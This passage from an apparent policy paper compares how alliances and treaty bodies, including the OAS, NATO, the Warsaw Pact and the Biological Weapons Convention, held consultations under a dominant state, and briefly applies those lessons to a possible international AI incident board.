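After the war the American states gave consultation a firmer legal basis. The Rio Treaty of 1947 is a mutual defence pact, and the Charter of 1948 created the Organization of American States (OAS). Each provides for Meetings of Consultation, on slightly different terms.

| | Rio Treaty | OAS Charter |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | An attack on an American state, or another threat to peace | Urgent problems of common interest |
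| Who may request a meeting | Any state that has ratified the treaty | Any member |
| Who decides to hold it | The OAS Council, by absolute majority | The same, but the Council's chair must call one at once after an armed attack |
| Votes needed for a decision | Two-thirds of the states that have ratified | Left to the meeting's own regulations |
| Effect | Sanctions bind every party, but no state has to use force | No general power to order sanctions |

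The Council consists of ambassadors in Washington, and it can act provisionally under the treaty until the ministers arrive. It did so in October 1962, when it endorsed the American quarantine of Cuba.

These rules made meetings harder to call than the Lima declaration had. In 1938, one minister could call a meeting, at least on paper, but from 1947 a request also needed a majority in the Council. The United States, though, got no veto and no extra votes. This goes against the expectation of Koremenos and colleagues that the largest contributor will have more control. Latin American diplomats had wanted a treaty that kept the United States engaged in the region while limiting its freedom to act alone, and an equal vote was part of the bargain.

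When American states are in a dispute with each other, the Rio Treaty also bars them from voting on it. This gives limited protection, because excluded states are left out of the total, which can lower the number of votes needed for two-thirds. The ministers also did not always apply the rule, and disputes could come before them as general threats to the peace, in which case no state was excluded from voting.

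### Cuba, 1962

In November 1961 Colombia requested a meeting about threats from outside the hemisphere, by which it meant the Soviet bloc and its links with Fidel Castro's Cuba. The Council agreed in December by 14 votes to 2, with five abstentions. The ministers met at Punta del Este, Uruguay, from 22 to 31 January 1962, more than ten weeks after the request.

The United States had hoped for sanctions, but the larger Latin American countries would not support them, so it settled for a resolution to exclude Cuba's government from the inter-American system. Fourteen states voted in favour, Cuba voted against, and Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Ecuador and Mexico abstained. The six abstaining states had roughly two-thirds of Latin America's population, and some of them argued that the Charter gave the ministers no power to exclude a member.

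Fourteen was exactly two-thirds of 21, so every vote in favour was needed. Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy who attended the conference, later wrote that Haiti's foreign minister had made his vote depend on American aid, and that the Americans gave in. This resembles the payments to Security Council members that Kuziemko and Werker found, though here an eyewitness reported the bargain. A two-thirds rule is meant to protect the minority, but it also lets a state demand more for the last vote needed.

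The ad hoc format helped Washington somewhat, giving it ten weeks to lobby before a conference that could hardly end without a decision on Cuba. But Washington also had to accept less than it wanted, because a narrow win over the region's largest states would have looked bad. A standing board might well have divided the same way, since governments that feared Cuban-backed revolts mostly voted for exclusion, and those with strong domestic opposition to American pressure mostly abstained. Argentina's armed forces disagreed with their president's decision, forced him to break relations with Cuba within days, and overthrew him in March.

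The two-thirds rule allowed the ministers to impose sanctions on Cuba, then prevented a majority from lifting them. In July 1964, after Venezuela complained that Cuba was arming guerrillas, the ministers voted 15 to 4 to require members to cut diplomatic relations and trade with Cuba. Venezuela did not vote because it was a party to the dispute. Mexico ignored the decision and suffered no penalty. Ten years later, 12 of 21 ministers voted to lift the sanctions, two fewer than needed. The United States abstained. The sanctions stayed in force until 1975.

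### The Dominican Republic, 1965

A revolt broke out in Santo Domingo on 24 April 1965, and American marines landed there on 28 April. The OAS Council took up the crisis the next day. The ministers' meeting, which Chile had requested, opened in Washington on 1 May, three days after the landing.

President Lyndon Johnson first justified the operation as a rescue of American citizens, but soon added that he was preventing a communist takeover. On 6 May the ministers voted to create an Inter-American Peace Force, which gave the troops already there international status. The vote was 14 to 5, with Chile, Ecuador, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay against and Venezuela abstaining. The 14 included the Dominican delegate, whose government had already fallen.

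Fourteen votes were again the minimum needed to pass. The ministers were meeting under the Charter, so the treaty's rule on interested parties did not apply, but it would not have changed the result. Without the United States and the Dominican Republic, the resolution would have needed 12 of the remaining 18 votes, and it had 12. The 1962 resolution on Cuba would also have passed if both Cuba and the United States had sat out, since it would have needed 13 of 19 votes and received 13.

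The ministers had to be called, and by the time they arrived, they could only decide what to do about troops who were already in place. But the Council was a standing body whose members worked in Washington. Johnson could have summoned its ambassadors within hours, and he did not wait for them either. A permanent board would have given other states a chance to object before the landing only if the United States had been willing to tell them about it.

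The meeting was more useful to Washington afterwards. A Brazilian general took command of the force, and six Latin American countries sent fewer than 2,000 people in total, while the American contingent reached about 23,000. The force left in 1966 after an election. Many Latin American governments concluded that the United States would use the OAS to approve what it had already done, and this influenced their later votes.

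Brazil's record is the best evidence for the rival explanation, that regional politics mattered more than the form of the body. It abstained in the 1962 vote on Cuba under an elected left-leaning government. By 1965 a military government had taken power, and Brazil sent the largest Latin American contingent to the Dominican Republic. The dominant state and the kind of meeting were the same, and the main change was in who governed Brazil.

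### Nicaragua, 1979

In 1979 the United States asked the ministers first, when Anastasio Somoza's dictatorship in Nicaragua was losing a civil war to the Sandinistas, a left-wing guerrilla movement. The ministers had begun a meeting on the crisis in September 1978 and never formally closed it, so they could resume quickly. On 21 June 1979 Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, proposed a broad interim government and an OAS peace force to keep order while that government took over.

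The force had almost no support. Many delegates saw it as a way to keep the Sandinistas out of power, and the Dominican operation had taken place only fourteen years earlier. On 23 June the ministers adopted a different resolution, which called for Somoza's immediate replacement and did not mention sending troops. Seventeen states, including the United States, voted for it. Nicaragua and Paraguay voted against, and five abstained. Somoza fled on 17 July, and the Sandinistas entered Managua two days later.

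Here the meeting clearly hindered Washington. By bringing its proposal to the ministers, the United States gave its opponents a chance to organise and reject the plan in public. Washington could have sent troops anyway, as it did in 1965, but President Jimmy Carter had little desire for an unpopular intervention without allies. In the bargaining model's terms, acting alone was worth much less to him than it had been to Johnson.

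The region had also turned against Somoza before the session opened. Mexico had broken relations with him in May, and Costa Rica, Panama and Venezuela were helping his opponents. A standing board of the same countries seems very unlikely to have approved the force. Through regular contact, Vance might have learned sooner that the proposal would fail, which could have spared him the embarrassment without changing the outcome.

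### The Falklands, 1982

Argentina, whose 1938 text had let any foreign minister call a meeting, used a similar right in 1982. On 2 April it invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory that it claims. As British ships sailed south, Argentina requested a meeting under the Rio Treaty. The United States, which was trying to mediate between its two allies, did not want a meeting but could not prevent one. The Council approved the request by 18 votes to none, with the United States, Colombia, and Trinidad and Tobago abstaining.

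The ministers met in Washington on 26 April. Two days later they backed Argentina's claim to the islands and called for a truce, by 17 votes to none. The United States abstained again, this time with Chile, Colombia, and Trinidad and Tobago. On 30 April it announced sanctions against Argentina and material support for Britain. The ministers reconvened in late May and, by the same margin, condemned the British attack and urged the United States to stop helping Britain, but it continued to do so.

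Argentina therefore had a large majority and the right to convene ministers, but got very little from either. Under the rules, 14 votes could have imposed binding sanctions on Britain, but Argentina never put them to a vote, probably because governments that would endorse its claim did not want to make sacrifices for its war. The resolutions left each country to decide what help to give.

The United States did suffer politically. A forum it had helped to create voted against it, and no other member took its side. The three other states that did not back Argentina only abstained. Many Latin American governments came to consider the treaty a failure because its strongest member had sided with a European power against another party to the treaty. Washington replied that the treaty did not protect a state that had attacked first. Neither argument has much to do with whether ministers meet on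 request or sit permanently. A standing board would have exposed the same split, perhaps on the day of the invasion instead of three weeks later.

### Venezuela, 2019

By 2019 the treaty had fewer parties. Mexico left in 2004, after its president called the treaty outdated, and Bolivia, Ecuador, Nicaragua and Venezuela withdrew in the following decade. Most of the governments that left were critics of the United States.

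The United States and many of its neighbours recognised Juan Guaidó, the head of the National Assembly, as Venezuela's president instead of Nicolás Maduro. The Assembly voted in July to rejoin the treaty. On 11 September the treaty's members in the OAS voted to call a meeting, with 12 in favour, five abstaining and one absent. They also rejected a Costa Rican amendment that would have ruled out the use of force.

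Guaidó's delegate cast one of the 12 votes. As in 1965, a delegate whose government did not control its country voted on what should happen there. His vote was not decisive, because only ten were needed.

The ministers met in New York on 23 September and agreed to investigate and sanction people linked to Maduro's government for corruption, drug trafficking and human rights abuses. Sixteen states voted for the resolution, Uruguay voted against it, and Trinidad and Tobago abstained. The resolution did not authorise force. Uruguay announced the next day that it would leave the treaty. In December, the ministers met again in Bogotá and added travel restrictions on named officials. In 2020, a new Uruguayan government reversed the decision to leave.

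Washington got a strong majority, partly because so many likely opponents had left. If Thompson is right, approval from such like-minded governments was also worth less. Regional politics explains much of the rest of Washington's support. Conservative governments had recently replaced left-wing ones in Brazil, Chile and elsewhere, and millions of Venezuelan refugees had arrived in neighbouring countries. Even so, several governments that wanted Maduro gone would not support an invasion, and the resolution went no further than sanctions.

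Maduro remained in power. After the disputed Venezuelan election of 2024, citizens collected signatures to have the treaty invoked again, but only a government can request a meeting. In January 2026 American forces seized Maduro in Caracas without authorisation from a Meeting of Consultation.

### Was it the form or the politics?

The convening and voting rules hardly changed between 1962 and 2019, so they cannot explain why the results varied so widely. The United States won narrowly in 1962 and 1965, lost in 1979 and 1982, and got a comfortable majority for limited measures in 2019. Changes of government, fear of Cuba, the memory of Santo Domingo and the departure of critics explain the variation much better.

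Because any member could ask for a meeting and a majority could grant it, Chile obtained one in 1965 on an American operation, and Argentina obtained one in 1982 against American wishes. Preparation took anywhere from a few days in 1965 to ten weeks in 1961 and 1962, so ministers who meet on request can gather quickly when their governments want them to.

These cases may still understate how much a dominant state gains when ministers meet only when called, because the ministers met in all five. In June 1954, rebels armed by the United States invaded Guatemala. The ministers were due to discuss the country in Rio de Janeiro on 7 July, but President Jacobo Árbenz resigned on 27 June and the meeting never took place.

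## What happened when the body sat permanently?

Guatemala's government fell ten days before the ministers were due to discuss it. The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) avoids that kind of delay because every ally has kept an ambassador at its headquarters since 1952, and the ambassadors meet at least weekly. The United States has always been by far NATO's strongest member. It also dominated two permanent boards that the American republics created in 1942, and the Soviet Union dominated the top committee of the Warsaw Pact, its Eastern European alliance. The weaker members of these four bodies gained very different amounts of influence from their seats.

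### How NATO's council became permanent

A request for consultation under Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty needs no majority, unlike one under the Rio Treaty. Consultation did not need a permanent body either. NATO's staff pointed out in a secret internal history that much emergency consultation could have gone through ordinary embassies (NATO, 1963).

At first the council consisted of foreign ministers who met occasionally. In May 1950 they created a body of deputies to sit between their meetings. The deputies' chairman, Charles Spofford, was also the American representative, so he both ran the discussion and argued the American case. The deputies disagreed about what the talks were for. In June 1951 the British deputy opposed weekly political discussions and said London had learned nothing new from the talks so far. The Norwegian deputy replied that much of the information had been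 of considerable interest to his government. A small foreign ministry has more to gain from a regular exchange than one that gets reports from its own staff in every capital.

The ministers, meeting at Lisbon in February 1952, replaced the deputies with permanent representatives, who worked on nothing else, and created a secretary general with an international staff. NATO's historians thought this post especially important because it gave the alliance a spokesman at the table who did not represent a government. The first secretary general, Lord Ismay, was British, and all his successors have been Europeans, while the supreme military commander in Europe has always been an American.

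The council held 17 restricted or informal meetings in 1952 and 66 in 1956. But on many subjects one ambassador made a statement, sometimes after the event, and nobody discussed it. Some of the smaller allies wanted to hear about the great powers' plans without having to give an opinion on them. The American position also shifted. In December 1953 President Eisenhower reportedly told Ismay that the council should consider anything that could affect NATO's operations, and John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, reportedly agreed. Four months later Dulles told the council that a country with worldwide interests might find it hard to consult in every case, and that in a sudden emergency it was more important to act than to discuss.

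### Suez and the Committee of Three

In autumn 1956 Britain and France went to war with Egypt without telling NATO's council. They had secretly agreed with Israel to attack Egypt and regain control of the Suez Canal, which Egypt had nationalised in July. NATO's historians call the consultation over Suez "notoriously insufficient and even, at times, non-existent". Yet the council held more restricted and informal meetings in 1956 than in any earlier year.

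Britain and France had not told Washington either, but the United States could respond without the council. It refused to support the falling pound until Britain agreed to withdraw, and it pressed for a ceasefire at the United Nations. Permanent seats had not stopped two middle powers from deceiving their strongest ally, and American financial pressure did more to end the operation than the ambassadors' discussions.

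The council had already asked three foreign ministers to advise on cooperation beyond defence: Halvard Lange of Norway, Gaetano Martino of Italy and Lester Pearson of Canada. It appointed them in May, before the canal crisis, and they prepared the substance of their report in September. In the text, which NATO still publishes, they insist that consultation means more than telling the council about decisions already taken. It should happen "in the early stages of policy formation, and before national positions become fixed". Their main proposals were these:

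- Members should inform the council of any development that significantly affects the alliance.
- A government should not adopt a firm policy or make a major announcement on such a matter without adequate advance consultation, unless circumstances make that obviously impossible.
- A government that departs from a consensus should explain its reasons to the council.
- The secretary general, like any member, should be able to raise any subject of common interest that is not purely domestic. He should also be able to offer his help in disputes between allies.
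- A committee of political advisers, one from each delegation, should prepare the council's discussions.

The governments approved the report in December 1956, after some changes. France disliked a line that would have required the secretary general to report each year on members' failures to consult, and the three ministers removed it. Dulles accepted advance consultation in principle, but said the American constitution would not allow the government to follow the rule literally on every occasion. He also said that the United States had defence agreements with 30 countries outside NATO.

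According to NATO's public account, *Report of the Committee of Three*, the ministers' work had a "resounding impact". But according to the secret history, which is probably more reliable because its writers had the minutes, the principles mostly repeated those of a 1951 committee, and governments had not followed them uniformly. The council did meet more often, with 127 sessions in 1958, and it had successes. When the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, sent Western leaders a series of letters in 1957, the allies discussed their draft replies and largely agreed on them. But of the 43 subjects that the council took up in private in 1960, about half were statements or reports that led to little or no discussion. The allies sought a common position on about ten, and reached general agreement on those.

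As in the Americas in 1936, the United States sometimes wanted more permanent arrangements than its allies did. In 1960 it proposed making a committee of experts on Africa permanent and creating a small group of eminent advisers who would not be subordinate to the council. Britain preferred ad hoc regional committees, and most ministers agreed. The allies did create an advisory group, but made it subordinate to the council.

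### When Washington had already decided

In July 1958 the American and British governments told the council they intended to send troops to Lebanon and Jordan. Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian who had succeeded Ismay, believed they wanted to know their allies' views. According to his report in *Non-Military Cooperation*, several allies expressed no opinion. The same thing happened that year when the United States reported on the crisis over Quemoy, an island off the Chinese coast that Beijing was shelling.

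The allies' silence about the landings may have been prudent, because an ally that commented might have had to share the blame for them. In 1956 Selwyn Lloyd, the British foreign secretary, had asked whether consultation made everyone responsible for the resulting decision. The Committee of Three had answered that it did on matters of common interest to the whole alliance, but the allies never agreed on which matters those were.

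The allies had no opportunity to comment in October 1962, when President Kennedy and his advisers spent nearly a week deciding in secret how to respond to Soviet missiles in Cuba. On 22 October, hours before Kennedy announced the naval quarantine, his envoy Dean Acheson saw President de Gaulle in Paris. De Gaulle asked whether Acheson had come to consult him or to inform him, and Acheson said it was to inform him. Acheson then briefed the NATO council.

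The allies supported the quarantine, but they did not learn that, as part of the settlement, Kennedy's brother Robert had privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its nuclear missiles from Turkey. Neither the Turkish government nor the council took part in that bargain, although the allies had agreed in 1957 to station such missiles in Europe.

In *Cooperation among Democracies* (1995), Thomas Risse-Kappen argues more charitably that Kennedy's circle gave great weight to allied interests, above all the safety of West Berlin, even when it did not consult the allies. If he is right, the allies had influence without consultation, but that influence depended on how well the Americans guessed what the allies wanted.

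The alert of October 1973 caused more open anger. Israel was fighting Egypt and Syria, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warned that he might send troops to the region unilaterally. On the night of 24 October, a handful of American officials raised the alert level of US forces worldwide, including those at bases in allied countries, and most allies heard about it afterwards.

Washington also complained that most European allies had refused to let it use their bases or airspace to supply Israel. American transport planes had to go through the Azores, with Portugal's reluctant consent. Control of their territory let the allies limit American operations in a way that their seats on the council did not. In June 1974 the allies again promised each other frank and timely consultation, in terms close to those of 1956.

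### The Nuclear Planning Group

The allies had more influence over plans for using nuclear weapons. By the mid-1960s the United States kept several thousand nuclear warheads in Europe. Many were in West Germany, which would have been the main battlefield in a war, but its government knew little about when or where American commanders would use them. After a plan for a jointly crewed nuclear fleet failed, Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, proposed that the allies share information and planning instead of weapons.

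NATO set up the Nuclear Planning Group in December 1966. The United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy had permanent seats, and other allies took turns in the remaining three. France did not join. Defence ministers met about twice a year, and a staff group of national officials worked in Brussels between meetings, so the group combined a ministerial meeting with a standing board.

McNamara gave the other ministers information that most of them had never had about weapons, targets and likely damage. National teams then studied what would happen if NATO used nuclear weapons on a European battlefield. The most important paper came from the British and West German defence ministries, under Denis Healey and Gerhard Schröder. It became the basis for provisional guidelines on the first use of tactical nuclear weapons, which NATO approved in 1969. The Americans had to negotiate over a draft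 written by two allies, which is unusual in a body with one dominant member.

The allies did not get a veto. Only the president could release American weapons, and the United States had promised since 1962 to consult them first, but only if time and circumstances allowed. The guidelines could influence what officials prepared for and what they would ask each other in a crisis, but no ally could enforce them.

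Washington also had an unusually strong reason to make concessions. It feared that West Germany might want its own nuclear weapons, and it was negotiating a treaty with Moscow to stop their spread. A role in nuclear planning made it easier for the German government to do without its own weapons. In the bargaining model's terms, the United States conceded more than it would have for most allies because it highly valued German cooperation.

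The group depended on the Americans to share their plans. In March 1983 its ministers had just met in Portugal when President Reagan announced a programme to defend the United States against ballistic missiles. The allies had almost no warning, although the programme could have undermined the strategy they had spent years working out.

### Nine requests under Article 4

Allies have made nine formal requests for consultation under Article 4, according to NATO. The dates and most of the causes below come from a list in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Как применялась 4-я статья устава НАТО*.

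| Date | Requested by | Reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2003 | Turkey | Expected war in Iraq | Extra air defences for Turkey |
| June 2012 | Turkey | Syria shot down a Turkish jet | Statement of support |
| October 2012 | Turkey | Syrian shells killed five people | Patriot missiles for Turkey |
| March 2014 | Poland | Russian action in Ukraine | Statement of support |
| July 2015 | Turkey | Terrorist attacks | Statement of support |
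| February 2020 | Turkey | Air strikes killed Turkish soldiers in Syria | Statement of support |
| February 2022 | Eight eastern allies | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | NATO activated defence plans and sent troops east |
| September 2025 | Poland | Russian drones in its airspace | New air defence operation, Eastern Sentry |
| September 2025 | Estonia | Russian fighters in its airspace | Statement condemning Russia |

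No NATO member invoked Article 4 in its first 53 years. Allies could already raise anything at the council's ordinary meetings, so a formal request mainly signalled that a matter was serious. The United States has never made one. Turkey has made five, according to CP24's *Explaining NATO's Article 4 after Estonia sought consultations over Russian airspace violation* (2025), and states near Russia made the rest.

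When Turkey made the first request, France, Germany and Belgium were blocking plans to defend it because they thought the plans implied acceptance of an American war in Iraq. The request guaranteed a discussion but did not end the deadlock. Six days later the allies moved the matter to NATO's Defence Planning Committee, in which France did not sit, and approved the plans there.

In 2026 the allies consulted often without invoking the article. On 12 August the ambassadors discussed Russian violations of Polish and Romanian airspace, according to Tastan Sevinc's *NATO condemns Russian airspace violations in Poland, Romania* (2026). On 20 November three Russian cruise missiles fell in Poland. The ambassadors met three days later and blamed Russia, and the supreme commander authorised the forward deployment of a surveillance aircraft, according to the statement in Enikos' *Στο πλευρό της Πολωνίας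 το NATO* (2026). Poland had planned a formal request but settled for this emergency meeting.

Unnamed officials gave two explanations for this. Kommersant's *Rapporteur*, which summarises a report by the outlet of that name, says the secretary general's office had advised members to use Article 4 sparingly, for fear that frequent requests would make it meaningless. Defence24's *Russian missiles in Poland. Allies cautious over NATO Article 4* relays a Reuters report that some European allies were holding back because they did not know how much support the United States would give them. Both may be true. A formal request that gets a weak response reveals more to an adversary than no request, so an ally can hesitate to use even an unrestricted right to convene.

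The foreign ministers met on 2 December and could not agree on any new measure against Russia, or even on a strong joint text. Several members had hoped that the supreme commander, American general Alexus Grynkewich, would brief the ministers on recent military contacts with Moscow. Jauns.lv's *NATO austrumu flanga valstu centieni panākt izlēmīgāku rīcību pret Krieviju*, a Latvian summary of a Politico report, cites two diplomats who said he did not. The allies still depended on an American officer for information about talks that concerned all of them. But Washington was not the only obstacle to agreement. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he saw no reason for dispute over a limited plan to let Poland shoot down missiles above Ukraine, but the secretary general said the allies had no consensus even on that.

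### Seven members in Montevideo

The Emergency Advisory Committee for Political Defense, which came out of the Rio meeting, was a much smaller board. It began work in Montevideo in April 1942. Its job was to study and coordinate measures against spying, sabotage and propaganda by Germany, Italy and Japan, and it could only make recommendations.

Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Mexico, the United States, Uruguay and Venezuela each named one member. The Pan American Union, the republics' joint office in Washington, had six weeks to organise the committee and did not have time for an election, according to *The Emergency Advisory Committee for Political Defense* (1944). Carl Spaeth, the committee's American member, co-wrote that article, so it is an insider's account. Formally, each member spoke for all 21 republics, and the committee banned the phrase "delegate of" a country from its documents.

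The committee was more active than one might expect of an advisory body. Eighteen governments appointed officials to work with it. Its members toured the capitals, met police and immigration authorities, and signed memoranda with them on what each country would do. The committee recommended that Axis nationals report to the authorities every three months, that governments detain or restrict those they thought dangerous, and that no republic admit new ones. It also urged governments to cancel the citizenship of naturalised immigrants who had taken part in subversion.

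Several documents suggest that the United States steered much of this. In a 1942 letter in U.S. State Department files, the writer, apparently Spaeth, asked for regular reports from American embassies and said he could hardly make the committee useful without them. Probably no other member had a comparable network. In January 1943 the American ambassador gave the committee a memorandum on Axis espionage in Argentina. Dawson (1943), in *The Ambassador in Uruguay (Dawson) to the Secretary of State*, reported that notices went out the same afternoon for a meeting the next day. The committee later published the memorandum, along with another on Chile. American accusations against the two governments thus became findings of the committee, on which both governments had seats.

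The measures against Axis nationals went furthest in May 1943, when the committee endorsed their transport to detention in the United States. According to GAIC, an organisation of former German American internees and their families, the US justice and state departments had drafted the resolution, and the practice had been under way for 18 months. The group is not neutral, but the deportations are well documented. Over the whole war, the United States brought in more than 6,000 people from Latin America this way, including about 4,000 Germans and over 2,000 Japanese, mostly from Peru. Many had done nothing to justify suspicion. Brazil and Mexico, which had seats on the committee, mostly dealt with Axis nationals at home.

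The committee also tried to coordinate the recognition of new governments. After a coup in Bolivia in December 1943, it recommended that the republics exchange information and consult before recognising any government that had taken power by force during the war, though each could still decide for itself. The State Department then suggested a meeting to compare what governments knew about Bolivia. In *The Ambassador in Uruguay (Dawson) to the Secretary of State*, Spaeth described counting likely supporters with the committee's Uruguayan chairman, Alberto Guani. They were sure of the Brazilian and Venezuelan members and almost sure of the Mexican, which would give them five votes out of seven with their own. They also discussed whether the committee should appear to take the initiative or whether the United States or another country should ask it to act.

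Guani had his own reasons for taking part in what looks like an American operation. He considered the recommendation on recognition his own initiative and thought the proposed meeting followed from it. Time reported that Argentina ignored the recommendation and recognised the Bolivian regime while the others were still consulting. Most other governments waited until June 1944, by which time the regime had dropped ministers whom Washington considered pro-German and had handed over Axis nationals. Much of the evidence comes from American files, which record more about what Americans did than about what Brazilians or Mexicans wanted. Even so, the committee seems to have served the dominant state well, because it received most of its evidence from one government and a majority of its seven members could speak for 21 governments.

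### A defence board that the OAS kept at a distance

The Inter-American Defense Board brought military officers from all the American republics together in Washington. The U.S. army and navy had opposed it because they thought such a large board would be slow and leak secrets, but the State Department wanted it as a sign of unity. During the war, the United States did its serious planning in separate two-country commissions with Brazil and Mexico, which left the board with little to decide.

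The board became more useful to the United States after 1945. An American general chaired it, American officers made up much of its staff, and it promoted common training and equipment, which in practice were American.

At the 1948 Bogotá conference that wrote the OAS Charter, Mexico and several other governments did not want a military organ inside the new organisation, and the conference refused to make the board one. The charter provided instead for an advisory defence committee that would meet only when ministers needed it, and they never convened it. A separate resolution let the board keep preparing defence plans until two-thirds of the governments voted to end its work. In 1967 Argentina, by then under military rule, proposed adding a permanent defence committee to the charter, but the other governments voted it down. The OAS did not make the board one of its entities until 2006.

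The refusal kept generals from gaining a formal voice in political decisions. But American influence inside the board rested on the chair, the staff and the training, so the refusal did little to reduce it. It may even have protected that influence, since a full organ of the OAS would have had to answer to the ambassadors on its Council.

### The Warsaw Pact's committee

The Soviet Union founded the Warsaw Pact with seven allies in May 1955. The treaty created a Political Consultative Committee, in which party leaders usually represented their countries. In practice the committee was more a series of summits than a standing board. In January 1956 it resolved to meet at least twice a year, but by the end of 1960 it had met only three times.

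At first the leaders came mostly to approve Soviet texts. The committee did not meet before Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian revolution in November 1956, and Nikita Khrushchev did not consult it before he sent missiles to Cuba. The United States also left its allies out of the decisions that led to the Cuban missile crisis, the most dangerous crisis of the period.

Laurien Crump argues in *The Warsaw Pact Reconsidered* (2015) that the smaller members gained a voice in the 1960s, as the committee met more regularly and they learned to use it. In 1963 Khrushchev wanted to admit Mongolia to the pact, but dropped the plan after Poland and Romania objected. In March 1969, days after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border, Soviet leaders wanted the committee to condemn China. Romania refused, and the final text did not mention China.

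These cases are good evidence that the smaller members had influence, but the regular meetings may not have been the cause. Soviet leaders wanted unanimous statements that would show a united bloc, so one member could spoil the effect by refusing to agree. Romania, which used this leverage most, opposed Soviet proposals in 1966 for more permanent machinery because it feared closer integration would limit its foreign policy. If its influence had come from frequent meetings, we would expect it to have wanted more of them. Poland did want more regular consultation, so the smaller members disagreed about which form served them better.

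Moscow could also move a subject out of the committee. The committee met in Sofia in March 1968, after Czechoslovakia had begun its reforms. Soviet leaders then dealt with those reforms in smaller meetings without Romania. In August, five members of the pact invaded Czechoslovakia without the full committee ever authorising it.

### Why some boards gave allies influence

How often a body met explains little about how much its members could influence the dominant state. NATO's ambassadors met every week but could not influence the 1973 US alert, while Romania blocked a Soviet text in a committee that met about once a year.

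It mattered more whether the strongest member needed something the others could refuse. The United States needed European bases and needed West Germany to go without nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union wanted its allies to sign a common statement. In Montevideo, the United States mainly wanted regional approval for measures it had already begun, which a majority of the seven members could give even if Argentina objected.

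Allies also did better when they were writing rules for a situation that had not yet arisen. The 1969 guidelines took years, giving British and German officials time to study the problem and produce a draft. In October 1962 and October 1973, the allies heard of American decisions only after American officials had made them. In these two crises, American leaders were restrained mostly by what they thought their allies would tolerate, whereas theories of self-binding predict that permanent institutions will restrain a dominant state.

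The members' own knowledge also mattered. American officials supplied most of the secret information in both the Nuclear Planning Group and the Montevideo committee. But Britain had its own nuclear weapons and West Germany knew the ground where a war would be fought, so their officials could challenge American assumptions. The Venezuelan member in Montevideo had no obvious way to check an American memorandum about spies in Buenos Aires.

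An AI incident board could develop in either direction. If its members draft escalation thresholds and rules for access to logs between incidents, those with capable technical institutes can influence the text before anyone knows which company it will embarrass. If they wait for the host state to bring them a file on a particular incident, they will be closer to the position of the members in Montevideo. The comparison with the Nuclear Planning Group is weakest on bargaining power, because few American allies could threaten to build a frontier model, whereas West Germany might have built a bomb. Most allies would have to bargain with things American developers need, such as access to their markets, sites for data centres and, in the Dutch case, the machines that make advanced chips.

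## What happens when the dominant state is the source of the problem?

When Russian drones entered Poland in 2025, the Polish government wanted to tell its allies everything it knew about the incursion. In alliance consultations, the threat usually comes from outside, and the member that asks for a meeting wants to share its evidence. An AI incident can instead begin in a company that the strongest member hosts. The evidence then belongs to the company or its government, and both may have reasons to withhold it. They may fear lawsuits and lost sales, or worry that a full description of the fault would help someone exploit it.

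The alliance model still suits some AI incidents. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model from an American laboratory, the US government would be a victim and would probably want its allies' help. For a case like the Medicare breach, the rules on biological weapons, nuclear accidents and infectious disease are closer precedents. Governments wrote them partly so they could question a state about something that began on its territory or under its control.

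### A meeting that the accused cannot prevent

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Under Article V, its members promise to consult one another about any problem in applying it. The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022) explains how they turned this promise into a procedure at later conferences. A member that wants a formal consultative meeting writes to Russia, Britain or the United States, the three depositaries that keep the treaty's official records. The depositaries must inform the other members immediately, hold an informal meeting within 30 days to settle the arrangements, and open the formal meeting within 60 days.

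A single request is enough to call a meeting, whereas a meeting under the Rio Treaty needs a majority in the Council. A complaint about the United States can also go through Moscow, so Washington cannot stop it by failing to pass it on. But the meeting reaches its conclusions by consensus, so either the accuser or the accused can block a finding.

Members have used the procedure twice, and both complaints were about the United States.

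### Cuba and the insects, 1997

On 21 October 1996, an American aircraft built to spray drug crops crossed Cuba with permission on its way to Colombia. A Cuban airline crew saw it release what looked like smoke. In December, Cuban officials found *Thrips palmi*, a crop-eating insect new to the country, in Matanzas province. Cuba concluded that the aircraft had dropped the insects and asked the United States for an explanation on 26 December.

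The United States replied that the pilot had seen the Cuban airliner below him and used a smoke generator to show his position. Cuba's formal complaint, reprinted in The Militant, dates this reply to 12 February 1997, while Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, gives 2 February. Cuba was not satisfied and raised the matter with the UN secretary-general and the UN Disarmament Commission, but neither took it further. The State Department called the accusation "deliberate disinformation". On 30 June Cuba invoked Article V through Russia.

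The formal meeting opened in Geneva on 25 August, 56 days after the request, and was chaired by a British ambassador, Ian Soutar. Some governments doubted that a treaty on germs and toxins covered insects, but they agreed to hear Cuba without settling the point. Both sides presented their cases on the first day. Cuba also asked for a mechanism to investigate, but the United States opposed this, saying it had already given the facts, and the meeting took no action on the proposal.

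According to a radio report kept by the Federation of American Scientists, Soutar said afterwards that the flight and the infestation were both clear, but that the meeting had not established a causal link between them. The BWC's *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) contains no finding. It records that some members thought the meeting had not had time to resolve everything, while others thought holding it had fulfilled the duty to consult.

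The members therefore gave themselves until the end of the year. Twelve states sent comments, some from their own technical experts, and Soutar and his six vice-chairs reviewed them. On 15 December, almost 14 months after the flight, he wrote to all the members that they could not reach a definitive conclusion, partly because of the technical complexity and partly because of "the passage of time".

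Cuba got a hearing before about 80 states and a written American account that all of them could read, but no access to the aircraft, its spraying equipment or the pilot. Zanders points out that the United States could have asked for an independent DNA analysis of the insects, and that Cuba could have sought an investigation by the UN secretary-general, but neither did. The procedure gave the other members no way to confirm the American explanation, though it may well have been true, since the insect had already reached neighbouring islands and could have arrived on its own.

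Still, both governments then dropped the matter. According to The Trench, the meeting managed the conflict well, even though it did not resolve the allegation.

### Russia and the Ukrainian laboratories, 2022

Soon after invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia accused the United States of paying for military biological research there. It took the accusation to the UN Security Council three times by May. On 13 June it sent the American government questions and supporting documents, and asked for a reply within ten days. The United States replied on the tenth day that the copies were mostly unreadable, and promised an answer within 30 days of receiving legible ones. Russia refused, and on 29 June asked for a formal consultative meeting.

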